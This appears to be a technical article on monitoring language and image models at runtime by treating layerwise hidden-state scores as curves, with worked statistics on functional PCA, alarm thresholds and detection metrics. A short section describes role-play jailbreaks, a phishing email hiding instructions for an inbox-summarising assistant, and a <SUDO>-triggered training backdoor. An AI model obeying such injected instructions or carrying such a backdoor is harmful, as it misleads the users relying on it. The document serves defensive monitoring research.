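# Functional data analysis of layerwise representations for runtime model monitoring

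## What a runtime monitor reads inside a model

A runtime monitor is a detector that scores a machine-learning model's inputs or outputs while the model is in use and raises an alarm when a score crosses a threshold. The simplest monitors use only the inputs and outputs themselves, while others use the numbers that the network computes in between. Each layer produces one set of these numbers, and the layers have a fixed order, so the sets can be studied with functional data analysis, the branch of statistics that treats a whole curve as a single observation. *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues, 2023) proposed doing this for image classifiers by reducing each layer's numbers to a single score and treating the scores, in order, as a curve over the layers. An image is suspect if its curve differs from the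 usual ones. Researchers have since taken similar measurements in language models, where some of the inputs worth catching are deliberate attacks.

### Layers and hidden states

A neural network computes its answer in stages called layers. A transformer, the standard design for language models, first splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then changes that vector, and the vector after a given layer is called the token's hidden state at that layer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model used repeatedly in monitoring experiments, has 28 layers, and each hidden state has 3,584 numbers. The much older GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, and each hidden state has 768 numbers.

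The change at each layer is an addition, known as the residual update:

$$h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))$$

Here $h(l)$ is the hidden state after layer $l$, and $f$ is what the next layer computes from it (each layer has its own $f$). In a transformer, $f$ has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes these parts as separate additions. After the last layer, the model turns the final hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

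Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the hidden state as the sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far. The difference between the hidden states of two adjacent layers, called the displacement, is then exactly what one layer contributed.

In a made-up network with two numbers per hidden state, a token starts at (1, 0). The first layer adds (2, 4), moving it to (3, 4), and the second adds (3, 4), moving it to (6, 8). Plotted, these states are three points joined by two straight lines. Real hidden states also move from point to point, often in thousands of dimensions. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) defines an input's trajectory as the ordered list of these points, from the token vectors before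 the first layer to the output of the last. For GPT-2 Small, the list has 13 entries.

The residual update also has the form of Euler's method, which approximates a smooth path with short straight steps. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2018) built on this similarity by replacing the stack of layers with a continuous path. In an ordinary network, however, the steps are not guaranteed to be short.

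Each token in a text has its own path through the layers. Pandey and colleagues average the hidden states over all tokens at each layer, so that prompts of different lengths become comparable. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) uses only the last token of the prompt. The word "trajectory" can mislead, because a layer curve follows the hidden state from layer to layer, while some monitors follow it from token to token. *TrajGuard* (2026) tracks it across tokens at a few chosen layers while the model is producing its reply.

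Some current models depart from the simple formula. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two large open models, describes a hidden state made of several parallel vectors. Each layer mixes these vectors together as well as adding to them. *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) describes Attention Residuals, a design from the Kimi team in which the input to each layer is a weighted average of earlier outputs instead of a running sum. In these models, the difference between neighbouring states is no longer one layer's contribution. According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), most interpretability techniques assume a single stream of hidden states and do not carry over directly to models with several. Monitors built on displacements would presumably need some rework too.

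### Inputs worth catching

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data used to train the model or calibrate the monitor. Such inputs can occur without an attacker. Dadalto and colleagues took classifiers for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and tested them on pictures from iNaturalist, a wildlife collection, in 110 classes outside those 1,000. Because these classifiers have no "none of these" option, they give each picture one of the 1,000 labels, sometimes with high confidence.

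The other threats are attacks, illustrated here with language models. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines a jailbreak as an attack by the model's own user to get around restrictions on its outputs. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) notes that role-play is a common method. For example, a user whose request for a dangerous recipe would be refused asks the model to play a character who never refuses, then asks that character for the recipe.

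In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model has to process, and the user may be the victim. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an invoice email that the security company Barracuda reported. The email contained hidden instructions for the assistant summarising the inbox to add a fake priority action, a change to a supplier's payment details. The employee would see only the summary.

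An attacker plants a backdoor earlier, during training, by adding examples that teach the model to behave in a chosen way whenever a trigger appears. In 2025 Anthropic and two British institutes tested this with documents in which the trigger `<SUDO>` came just before gibberish. With 250 such documents in the training data, models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produced gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. Ordinary testing would miss this because the tester has no reason to type the trigger.

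Min and colleagues argue that these three attacks often leave no sign in the prompt alone but may leave one in the hidden states. Running their monitor requires access to those states, which customers who reach a model only through a company's interface do not have.

### Detectors with and without labels

An anomaly detector learns only from normal inputs and flags inputs that deviate from them. The operator collects a calibration set of normal examples, measures how their hidden states usually behave, and sets the alarm threshold based on how much those states vary. Min and colleagues use this method to detect backdoors and jailbreaks, with 200 clean prompts and no attack examples.

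A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on labelled hidden states. For example, *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) uses a logistic regression on the hidden state of the prompt's last token at one layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over four versions of the same physics problem. Before the model generates any tokens, the probe outputs the probability that the model's answers to that family of prompts are sensitive to a shortcut. The labelled data are 70 sensitive families and 65 stable ones.

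Probing requires the analyst to decide in advance what to look for, as Pandey and colleagues point out. Labels for one kind of bad input may also help little in detecting another. Dadalto and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional toy example, where a linear detector fitted to one set of outliers misses other outliers across whole regions. An anomaly detector avoids that problem, but it does not measure harm. A harmless question in Welsh could trigger it if the calibration set was all English, and an attack that leaves the hidden states looking normal will go undetected.

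Both classifiers and anomaly detectors can use one layer or many. A comparison between a curve-based anomaly detector and a one-layer probe therefore varies both the type of monitor and the number of layers, so any difference in performance is hard to attribute to the curve.

### From thousands of numbers to one

A layer curve has one number per layer, but the network's hidden state has hundreds or thousands at each layer, so it must be reduced. Projection, probably the easiest reduction to picture, measures how far the hidden state reaches along a chosen direction. In the two-number network, projecting on the first axis turns the path (1, 0), (3, 4), (6, 8) into the curve 1, 3, 6. Projection discards everything at right angles to the direction, so (3, 4) and (3, −40) both become 3, and a monitor that uses a badly chosen direction can miss an attack completely.

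Dadalto and colleagues take their directions from the training data. At each layer they compute the average hidden state $\mu_{l,y}$ of every class $y$, project the new input's hidden state $z_l$ on each of these averages, and weight the results by the probability $\sigma_y(x)$ that the classifier finally gives to the class:

$$d_l(x) = \sum_y \sigma_y(x)\,\lVert z_l\rVert \cos\angle(z_l, \mu_{l,y})$$

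The weights come from the network's final output, so if the classifier is confidently wrong, the number at every layer mostly reflects the wrong class.

A monitor can also measure how far a hidden state is from normal examples. Plain distance works poorly because some coordinates vary much more than others across normal inputs. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by scaling each deviation by how much the data normally vary in that direction. Suppose that normal hidden states at some layer average (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in the first coordinate and 4 in the second. The state (3, 4) then lies at a distance of $\sqrt{(3/1)^2 + (4/4)^2} \approx 3.2$, and most of that comes from the first coordinate, even though the second is further from zero. The distance doesn't show the direction of the deviation, so (−3, −4) gets the same score.

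This simple version treats each coordinate separately. The full version also accounts for coordinates that vary together, but 200 examples are far too few to estimate the more than eight million variances and covariances it needs for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers.

The third reduction keeps only the size of the displacement between adjacent layers. In the toy network, the two steps have lengths of about 4.5 and 5. This reduction discards the position of the path and the direction of each step, and it works only where adjacent layers have the same width. Many image networks change width between some layers, and the subtraction is undefined there. Even in transformers, the size of a step is meaningful only relative to its own layer. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) measures displacements relative to the hidden state and finds that the later layers contribute less.

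Reductions can also be combined. Min and colleagues first compute the displacement, then its Mahalanobis distance from normal displacements at that layer, so a step of ordinary length in an unusual direction still scores high.

The scores from different layers then need a common scale. Min and colleagues subtract each layer's mean score on normal data and divide by the standard deviation, whereas Dadalto and colleagues divide by the largest value in the training data. The shape of a layer curve depends partly on this choice. For example, Min and colleagues' method makes the average of the calibration curves a flat line at zero, whatever it looked like before.

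### Measuring a monitor

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random bad input scores above a random normal one. Suppose a monitor gives four normal inputs the scores 1, 2, 3 and 6, and two attacks the scores 5 and 8. The attack scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

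AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but a working monitor needs one. If this monitor raises an alarm at any score above 4, it catches both attacks but also flags one in four normal inputs, a false-positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 7 lowers the false-positive rate to zero, but it also lowers the detection rate, the share of attacks caught, to 50%. A detection rate therefore means little without the corresponding false-positive rate, and a fair comparison fixes the false-positive rate first, say at 1%.

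Detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a given false-positive rate. A detector that scores half of all attacks above every normal input and cannot tell the other half from normal inputs has an AUROC of 0.75. So does a detector that scores every attack above exactly three quarters of the normal inputs and below the rest. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the first detector catches about half the attacks and the second catches none. At 25%, the first catches fewer than two thirds and the second catches all of them.

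Another measure for attacks is the residual attack success rate, the share of attack inputs that still succeed with the monitor in place. If 60 of 100 attacks would succeed on the unprotected model, but the monitor blocks 90 of the 100 and only 6 of the remaining 10 succeed, the residual rate is 6%. Min and colleagues instead define the rate as the share of misbehaviour-inducing inputs that pass the detector, which would be 10% here.

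Their own results show why this number needs a false-positive rate beside it. On Qwen2.5-7B their monitor cut the mean success rate of backdoor attacks to 0.9%, but it also blocked 15.2% of clean inputs, roughly one in seven, although they had set the threshold to aim for 10%. (How many of a monitor's alarms are genuine is a further matter, which depends on how rare attacks are.)

### The question and three answers

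Researchers disagree about whether treating an input's path through the layers as a curve, and using statistics built for curves, detects bad inputs more reliably than simpler methods do. One view is that the order of the layers carries information, so a detector should compare whole curves, for instance with functional PCA, which finds the main ways a set of curves varies around its mean. Another is that the layers' scores are just a vector, and that a detector which accounts for how the scores vary together would do equally well with the scores in any order. A third is that the useful signal is mostly at one depth, where a good probe can detect it without the other layers.

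## How functional data analysis describes a set of curves

To compare whole layer curves, a monitor needs a description of how normal curves vary and a measure of how far a new curve departs from them. Statisticians developed both for other kinds of data. The usual examples are growth charts and records of movement, in which each child or runner supplies one curve measured at many points. Wang, Chiou and Müller (2015), in *Review of Functional Data Analysis*, credit the field's name to papers that James Ramsay published in 1982 and 1991, and trace its ideas to the 1950s.

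The tutorial *Functional Data Analysis* (Gertheiss, Rügamer and colleagues, 2023) uses the motion of runners' knees and hips while one foot is on the ground as its example, with 101 measurements per curve. The same formulas apply to a layer curve, although it has far fewer points (28 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) and its horizontal axis is network depth instead of time.

### From points to a curve

Suppose a monitor has computed one number $y_j$ at each of $L$ layers, at positions $t_1, \dots, t_L$. The standard model treats these numbers as readings from an underlying smooth curve $x(t)$, each with some random error:

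$$y_j = x(t_j) + \varepsilon_j$$

A basis expansion writes the unknown curve as a weighted sum of $K$ simple functions fixed in advance:

$$x(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k\,\phi_k(t)$$

The most common choice for $\phi_k$ is a set of B-splines, smooth bumps that are each non-zero over only a short stretch of the axis. Finding the curve now means finding the weights $c_k$. With enough bumps the sum can pass through every point, errors included, so the fit needs a restraint. Following Ramsay and Silverman (2005), whose textbook is a standard reference, statisticians usually measure roughness by the integrated squared second derivative. They choose the weights that minimise

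$$\sum_{j=1}^{L}\bigl(y_j - x(t_j)\bigr)^2 + \lambda \int x''(t)^2\,dt$$

The first term is the misfit. The second is zero for a straight line and large for a curve that bends sharply. The smoothing parameter $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. When $\lambda$ is zero, the curve follows the points as closely as the basis allows, and as $\lambda$ grows, the curve approaches the best-fitting straight line. A common way to pick $\lambda$ is generalised cross-validation, which estimates how well the smoothed curve would predict points left out of the fit.

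An example with three layers shows how this smoothing flattens a spike. Suppose the scores are 0, 1 and 0, and we replace the integral with the squared second difference, $(x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3)^2$. With $\lambda = 1/6$, the best fit is (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), so the peak loses a third of its height and its neighbours rise. As $\lambda$ becomes very large, all three values approach 1/3 and the spike disappears.

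This matters for monitoring because a jump at a single layer might be what reveals an attack. The error term also suits layer curves poorly. A knee sensor is noisy, but running the same input through the same network gives essentially the same numbers every time, so whatever smoothing removes from a layer curve is something the network computed.

Nor is the best amount of smoothing for drawing a curve necessarily the best for detecting anything. Carroll, Delaigle and Hall (2013) reported numerical work in which classifying curves called for smoothing parameters of "highly non-standard sizes", even with a fairly simple classifier. Gertheiss and colleagues add two warnings about smoothing first and analysing afterwards. The later steps treat the smoothed curves as if they were exact, and smoothing can fail outright when a curve has only a few points. Dadalto and colleagues avoid the problem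 by joining the layer scores with straight lines and not smoothing at all. (Whether layers form a smooth axis in the first place is a separate question, for later.)

### Functional PCA

The description of normal curves starts with two averages over the calibration set. One is the mean curve, $\mu(t)$. The other is the covariance function,

$$C(s,t) = \mathrm{E}\bigl[(X(s)-\mu(s))(X(t)-\mu(t))\bigr]$$

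where $X$ is a random normal curve. $C(s,t)$ is positive if inputs that score above average at depth $s$ also tend to score above average at depth $t$, and $C(t,t)$ is the ordinary variance at depth $t$.

Functional PCA (principal component analysis) looks for the pattern of deviation that accounts for most of this variation. Take any weight function $\psi(t)$ of unit length, meaning $\int \psi(t)^2\,dt = 1$. A curve's score on it is

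$$\xi = \int \bigl(X(t)-\mu(t)\bigr)\,\psi(t)\,dt$$

and over all normal curves this score has the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\xi) = \iint \psi(s)\,C(s,t)\,\psi(t)\,ds\,dt$$

The first component is the $\psi$ that makes the variance as large as possible. The unit-length condition keeps the problem from being trivial, since otherwise doubling $\psi$ would quadruple the variance. Maximising with a Lagrange multiplier $\eta$ for that condition gives

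$$\int C(s,t)\,\psi(s)\,ds = \eta\,\psi(t)$$

so $\psi$ must be an eigenfunction of the covariance: applying $C$ to it only rescales it. Multiplying both sides by $\psi(t)$ and integrating shows that $\eta$, the eigenvalue, equals the variance of the score. The first component is therefore the eigenfunction with the largest eigenvalue. The second has the largest variance among functions at right angles to the first, and so on. Every curve is then the mean plus its scores times the components:

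$$X(t) = \mu(t) + \sum_{m=1}^{\infty} \xi_m\,\psi_m(t)$$

The scores are uncorrelated across normal curves. If the sum stops after $M$ terms, no other set of $M$ functions gives a smaller average squared error.

Software evaluates the covariance on a grid and finds the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix. When all curves share one grid, as layer curves from one model do, Wang and colleagues point out that the observations are multivariate data. Smoothing is then the main step specific to functional data analysis, and it can also be applied to the components. Ramsay and Silverman penalise a component's roughness, and Silverman's *Smoothed functional principal components analysis by choice of norm* builds the penalty into the definition of unit length.

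The number of components to keep is a matter of judgement. *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* (Centofanti, 2025), a review of methods for detecting faults in industrial processes, reports that people usually keep enough to explain 70–90% of the variation, while Gertheiss and colleagues mention 95% or 99%. For the runners' knee curves, four components explain about 83%. The first mostly separates curves with higher peaks and lower valleys from flatter ones.

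Components also capture differences in timing. In one of Ramsay and Silverman's examples, an otherwise ordinary curve has an extreme score on the second component because its subject moved through the cycle faster than average. Registration, which lines up matching features before the analysis, would remove some or all of such a difference.

### Two alarm scores

A new curve can be unusual by varying in a familiar way but too much, or by varying in a way that normal curves don't. Centofanti's review builds its monitoring scheme on one score for each. The first adds up the squared component scores after dividing each by its normal variance:

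$$T^2 = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\xi_m^2}{\eta_m}$$

This is a squared Mahalanobis distance in the space of the $M$ retained components. The second is the squared size of whatever those components cannot reproduce:

$$Q = \int \Bigl(X(t) - \mu(t) - \sum_{m=1}^{M} \xi_m\,\psi_m(t)\Bigr)^2 dt$$

The monitor raises an alarm if either score exceeds its own threshold.

In a made-up network with five layers, each with a weight of one, integrals become sums. The mean curve is (0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6). Normal curves vary along a single component, $\psi = (0, 0, 1, 1, 1)/\sqrt{3}$, with variance 0.03, so their values at the last three layers rise and fall together, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and their values at the first two layers stay constant.

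If an input adds 0.3 to each of the last three layers, its component score is $0.9/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.52$. Squaring this gives 0.27, and dividing by 0.03 gives a scaled score of 9. The component reproduces the whole deviation, so the residual is 0. A second input adds 0.4 at layer 2 only. The component has no weight there, so the scaled score is 0 and the residual is $0.4^2 = 0.16$. A monitor using only the scaled score would miss the second input, however large the deviation at layer 2.

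Most deviations are a mixture:

| Change to the mean curve | Scaled score $T^2$ | Residual $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 at layers 3, 4 and 5 | 9 | 0 |
| +0.4 at layer 2 | 0 | 0.16 |
| +0.3 at layer 3 only | 1 | 0.06 |
| +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 at layers 3, 4, 5 | 0.11 | 0.027 |

In the last row, the value at every layer is within one standard deviation of normal, so checking the layers one at a time would find nothing. But layer 4 is down while layers 3 and 5 are up, a pattern that never occurs in normal curves, and this shows up in the residual.

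If the component scores follow a normal distribution, $T^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per retained component. *Robust Multivariate Functional Control Chart* (2022) uses this distribution to obtain its threshold. With one component, a $T^2$ of 9 corresponds to three standard deviations, and about 0.27% of normal inputs would exceed it. The residual has no such built-in scale. Normal curves in the toy model have no residual, so a residual of 0.16 is clearly abnormal there, but it could be ordinary in a real network.

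Centofanti therefore sets both thresholds from data. One part of the calibration set is used to estimate the mean, the components and their variances. The rest is held out to estimate the usual ranges of the two scores. Because either score can trigger the alarm, each gets half of the permitted false-positive rate. For a total rate of 1%, 0.5% of the held-out normal curves exceed each threshold. This requires a lot of data. For example, even if all of Min and colleagues' 200 clean prompts were used to set the thresholds, only one prompt would exceed each.

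Centofanti's own example uses 144 ferry voyages, with curves for carbon dioxide emissions, speed and two wind components. Centofanti fits the model to 104 voyages and sets the thresholds using the other 40. Several of 50 further voyages on the same route cross a threshold. One crosses only the $T^2$ threshold, probably because of an abnormal crosswind, and another crosses the thresholds for both scores, with every variable contributing. The voyages were not labelled as faulty or sound, so the example shows how to read an alarm but gives no detection rate.

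Everything above assumes that the calibration set contains only normal inputs. Wang and colleagues warn that functional PCA is not robust to outliers, because variances and covariances depend on squared deviations. Suppose one in five calibration inputs had the bump of 0.4 at layer 2, independently of the other layers. The bump would become a second component, with a variance of 0.0256. If the monitor retained that component, a new input with the same bump would get a scaled score of only 4 and no residual, so it would probably pass. Robust versions of functional PCA exist for this reason.

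### Several numbers per layer

The theory allows more than one number per layer. For example, a monitor could record both the length of each displacement and its angle to the previous one. Each input then has two curves, or one curve whose value at each depth is a vector.

Running functional PCA on each curve separately is simple, but it can hide how the curves vary together. *Multivariate Functional Principal Component Analysis for Data Observed on Different (Dimensional) Domains* (Happ and Greven, 2015) illustrates the problem with 39 recordings of hip and knee angles during walking. Three components per joint explained 94.4% of the variation at the hip and 87.5% at the knee, but nearly all the hip scores correlated with the knee scores. Three components shared by both joints, each with a hip part and a knee part, explained 85.3% of the combined variation, using three uncorrelated scores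 per walker instead of six.

The only change to the mathematics is in how to multiply two observations together. For observations $f$ and $g$ with $P$ curves each, the product sums over the curves:

$$\langle\langle f, g \rangle\rangle = \sum_{p=1}^{P} w_p \int f_p(t)\,g_p(t)\,dt$$

Means, covariances, components and both alarm scores are defined as before. Happ and Greven also give a convenient way to compute the components by running functional PCA on each curve, putting all the scores side by side, and running ordinary PCA on those scores.

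The weights $w_p$ matter when the curves have different units. Without them, a displacement length that varies by tens would dominate an angle that varies by fractions of a radian. Centofanti divides every curve by its standard deviation at each point, as Min and colleagues do at each layer. Happ and Greven prefer one weight for each whole curve, because dividing point by point reduces the influence of the regions where curves vary most, and those may be informative. For a monitor, the choice determines whether a shift of a given size counts equally at layers where the curves vary little and at layers where they vary a lot. There is some reason to use Centofanti's scaling for anomaly detection, since a small shift at a layer where the curves rarely vary may be more unusual than a large one elsewhere.

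In principle, the vector could be the entire hidden state, which for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is about 100,000 numbers per input. With 200 calibration inputs, PCA can find at most 199 components with nonzero variance, so all other directions would fall in the residual.

### Magnitude, shape and data depth

Statisticians usually sort unusual curves into two kinds. A magnitude outlier has values outside the usual range, while a shape outlier follows an unusual pattern and may stay within that range. In the five-layer network, raising the last three layers by 0.3 produces a magnitude outlier, and the zigzag of ±0.1 produces a shape outlier. A finer scheme by Mia Hubert and colleagues first separates persistent outliers from isolated ones, which are unusual only over a very short interval, like the bump at layer 2.

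*A Geometric Perspective on Functional Outlier Detection* (Herrmann and Scheipl, 2021) argues that these categories are too vague to build on. Published definitions of a magnitude outlier differ, and a curve with a late peak is a shape outlier if the other curves are well aligned, but not if timing varies from curve to curve. The categories also work best when all normal curves scatter around a single mean. This last objection seems to apply to language models, where code and conversation prompts might well produce two separate groups of layer curves, with an average that resembles neither.

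An alternative approach assumes that normal curves, however many points they have, differ in only a few ways, so they lie on a low-dimensional surface (a manifold) within the space of all possible curves. An off-manifold outlier comes from a different process and lies off this surface. An on-manifold outlier lies on the surface, but at its sparsely populated edge. If the surface is flat, functional PCA estimates it directly. The residual $Q$ then measures a curve's distance from the surface, and $T^2$ measures how far the curve lies from the center along the surface. Differences in timing tend to make the surface curved, and flat components then fit it less well.

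Herrmann and Scheipl also tested whether curves need special detectors. They converted each curve into a short list of coordinates that preserve the distances between curves, then applied the local outlier factor, a general-purpose method that flags points in unusually empty neighbourhoods. With the usual squared-difference distance, these coordinates are the same as functional PCA scores, apart from a rotation. This approach did at least as well as methods designed for functional data across many synthetic and real datasets, so describing the curves well seems to have mattered more than using a detector made for curves.

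Another approach ranks curves by how central they are instead of breaking them into components. It measures centrality with functional data depth, which is unrelated to network depth. A curve has high depth if it lies near the center of the sample. One version, band depth, treats the region between every pair of sample curves as a band and calculates the fraction of bands that contain the curve along its whole length.

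For example, four normal inputs might give flat curves at heights 1, 2, 3 and 4 over three layers. These curves form six pairs, and each pair bounds a band. A flat curve at 2.5 lies inside four of the six bands, so its depth is 4/6, or 0.67. A flat curve at 5 lies inside none, so its depth is 0. A zigzag (1.5, 3.5, 1.5) stays inside only the widest band, so its depth is 1/6, although none of its values is unusual. Modified band depth instead averages, over all the bands, the share of the axis on which the curve is inside. The zigzag is inside three of the six bands at each layer, so its modified depth is 0.5, not far below the 0.67 of the flat curve at 2.5. The strict version is more sensitive to shape here, but a stray value at a single layer can also remove most of an otherwise normal curve's strict depth.

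The functional boxplot uses depth to flag outliers. The deepest curve serves as the median, and the deepest half of the curves defines a central envelope. The method extends this envelope by 1.5 times its height in each direction, as in an ordinary boxplot, and flags any curve that goes outside the extended envelope. In the example, the central envelope runs from 2 to 3 and the extended one from 0.5 to 4.5, so the boxplot flags the flat curve at 5 but not the zigzag. The functional bagplot can miss other outliers because it uses only the first two component scores. For the knee curves in Gertheiss and colleagues' tutorial, those scores capture about 62% of the variation, so a runner who was unusual only in the remaining 38% would look normal.

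### Classifying curves with labels

All of these methods are anomaly detectors. If the operator also has labelled attacks, the curves can train a classifier, which amounts to a probe whose input is the layer curve instead of a hidden state. The direct counterpart of the logistic regression used in many probes is functional logistic regression. If $p$ is the probability that curve $x$ comes from an attack, then

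$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \int x(t)\,\beta(t)\,dt$$

Ordinary logistic regression has one coefficient per variable. In functional logistic regression, the coefficients form a curve, $\beta(t)$, which is large and positive at depths where a high value is evidence of an attack and near zero where the value is irrelevant. Fitting the model usually means either limiting the roughness of $\beta$ or expressing both $\beta$ and the observed curve in a few components. Either way, the calculation becomes an ordinary logistic regression with a manageable number of coefficients.

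In the five-layer network, let $\alpha = -3$ and $\beta = (0, 10, 0, 0, 0)$. The mean curve has a log-odds of $10 \times 0.1 - 3 = -2$, or a probability of 12%. The input with the bump at layer 2 has a log-odds of 2, or 88%. The input with the last three layers raised by 0.3 also gets 12%, despite its high $T^2$ of 9, because this classifier gives weight only to layer 2. A coefficient curve concentrated at one depth, like this one, would also be evidence that the other layers add little.

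Gertheiss and colleagues predicted runners' sex from their hip acceleration. The coefficient curve peaked between 70% and 80% of the way through the foot's contact with the ground, where the men's and women's curves separate very well. A competing method compared runners by the distance between their component scores and did much worse, because that distance gave no extra weight to this part of the curve. Functional PCA also ignores the labels, so its components may not separate the classes.

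The centroid classifier is simpler still. *The Mahalanobis distance for functional data with applications to classification* (2013) describes it as probably the fastest and simplest method for curves: assign a new curve to the class with the closer mean. The version that Aurore Delaigle and Peter Hall proposed in 2012 first reduces each curve to a single number by multiplying it by a weight function $w(t)$ and integrating, then compares that number with the two class means reduced in the same way. The result depends on $w$. Let $\delta_m$ be the difference between the class means along component $m$, and $\eta_m$ the variance of curves within a class along it. Delaigle and Hall's choice is

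$$w(t) = \sum_m \frac{\delta_m}{\eta_m}\,\psi_m(t)$$

A component gets a large weight if the difference between classes along it is large relative to how much curves ordinarily vary. Even a small difference can therefore produce a large weight if curves hardly vary along that component.

### Near-perfect classification

Delaigle and Hall then proved something surprising about this simple rule. Berrendero, Cuevas and Torrecilla (2015), in *On near perfect classification and functional Fisher rules via reproducing kernels*, restate the theorem. It assumes that both classes are equally common, that their curves follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance function, and that only the means differ. Everything depends on the sum

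$$S = \sum_{m=1}^{\infty} \frac{\delta_m^2}{\eta_m}$$

If $S$ is finite, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach is $1 - \Phi(\sqrt{S}/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the centroid rule reaches it. If $S$ is infinite, the lowest possible error rate is zero, and centroid rules approach it as they use more components.

For example, suppose attacks raise the last three layers of the five-layer network by 0.3 on average. That component contributes $0.27/0.03 = 9$ to the sum, so the lowest possible error is $1 - \Phi(1.5)$, or 6.7%. If attacks also raise layer 2 by 0.4, and layer 2 now varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, this adds $0.16/0.01 = 16$. The total is then 25, and the lowest possible error falls to 0.6%.

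A true curve has infinitely many components, so their contributions can add up without limit even as the difference between the classes shrinks. If $\delta_m = 1/m$ and $\eta_m = 1/m^2$, every component contributes exactly 1. The error is 16% with four components and 2.3% with sixteen, and it approaches zero as more are added. If instead $\delta_m = 1/m^2$ with the same variances, the contributions add up to about 1.64, and the error never drops below 26%. The outcome depends on how slowly the difference between the classes shrinks compared with the normal variation.

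Berrendero and colleagues explain the perfect case in terms of probability. When $S$ is infinite, the two distributions are mutually singular, which means that some set of curves contains practically every curve from one class and practically none from the other. In finitely many dimensions, two Gaussian distributions with the same covariance always overlap unless the classes differ in a direction with no variation. The original toy network had such a direction because its layer 2 never varied, but real data seldom have one.

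A layer curve has one value per layer, so its sum has at most $L$ terms and stays finite. One of Berrendero and colleagues' cases can be used to check how close to perfect classification could come. Suppose normal variation is Brownian motion, a random path built from independent steps, and attacks add $\sqrt{t}$ to it as $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The sum is infinite here because the squared slope of $\sqrt{t}$ has an infinite integral, so an observer who saw the whole path could classify without error. But the lowest possible error is about 25% with 28 equally spaced values and still about 20% with 1,000.

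Those figures assume that the means and variances are known. A real classifier must estimate them, and *Fast Convergence on Perfect Classification for Functional Data* (2021) warns that near-perfect classification may take a large sample even when Delaigle and Hall's condition holds. Small variances cause the most trouble, because dividing by an underestimate gives a component far too much weight. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect near-perfect detection from 28 layers and a few hundred labelled prompts. The formula for $S$ is still useful, because it gives weight to any layer or combination of layers where attacks shift the curve by more than its normal variation, even if the shift is small in absolute terms.

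## The case for treating the path through the layers as a curve

Each layer starts from the previous layer's hidden state, so neighbouring layers tend to give an input similar scores. Dadalto and colleagues plotted the correlations between layer scores on training images and found that these correlations followed the order of the layers. They argue that earlier detectors did not use this information because they treated each layer's score separately.

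Correlation between layers can make small deviations informative. Suppose the scores at two neighbouring layers each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The difference between them has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2(0.9) = 0.2, so its standard deviation is about 0.45. An input that scores +1 at the first layer and −1 at the second is ordinary at each layer, but the difference of 2 is about 4.5 standard deviations from its mean.

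A detector that uses the covariance of the scores would catch this without using the fact that the two layers are neighbours. The example therefore supports analysing the layers jointly, but not the stronger claim that they should be treated as a curve. With the order, we also know in advance which scores should agree. The scores from 28 layers have 406 variances and covariances, and a calibration set of 200 prompts gives rough estimates of many of them. If we assume that normal curves change gradually, there is much less to estimate. The order also lets us measure patterns that can't be defined for an unordered vector. For example, an attack might start among harmful prompts and end among harmless ones, or push a score up earlier than usual.

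### The projection curve

Dadalto and colleagues wanted to combine layers without examples of abnormal images, which earlier methods usually needed to choose a weight for each layer.

Their layer scores are the probability-weighted projections on class averages described earlier, with the raw class scores at the network's output counted as one more layer. After rescaling each layer by its largest training score, they average the training curves to get a reference curve $\bar u$. A new image with the rescaled curve $u(x)$ then gets the score

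$$s(x) = \sum_{j} u_j(x)\,\bar u_j$$

and the detector flags it if the score is too low.

If the reference curve is (0.4, 0.5, 0.6), an image that follows it exactly scores 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.77, while an image with the lower curve (0.1, 0.2, 0.5) scores 0.44. But the curve (0.65, 0.3, 0.6) also scores 0.77, even though it falls from the first value to the second where the reference rises. A curve twice as high as the reference scores 1.54, so the detector rates it as safer than a typical image.

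The score therefore measures the height of the curve, giving more weight to layers where the reference is high. It corresponds to a component score along one fixed direction and has no equivalent of the residual $Q$ to detect unusual shapes. As Dadalto and colleagues note, this is a linear model of the layer scores, and shuffling the layers would not change it. This first score thus falls short of what the functional framing suggests. They call the method a baseline and expect better results from measures that go beyond an inner product.

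### Results on image classifiers

The main experiments used five ImageNet classifiers and four collections of unfamiliar images: iNaturalist, SUN and Places (both scenes), and Textures (surfaces and patterns). On ResNet-50, the curve score had an average AUROC of 0.945. ReAct, which clips unusually large activations, was the best of the twelve other methods compared, with 0.930. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the curve score detected 74.5% of the unfamiliar images and ReAct detected 67.8%.

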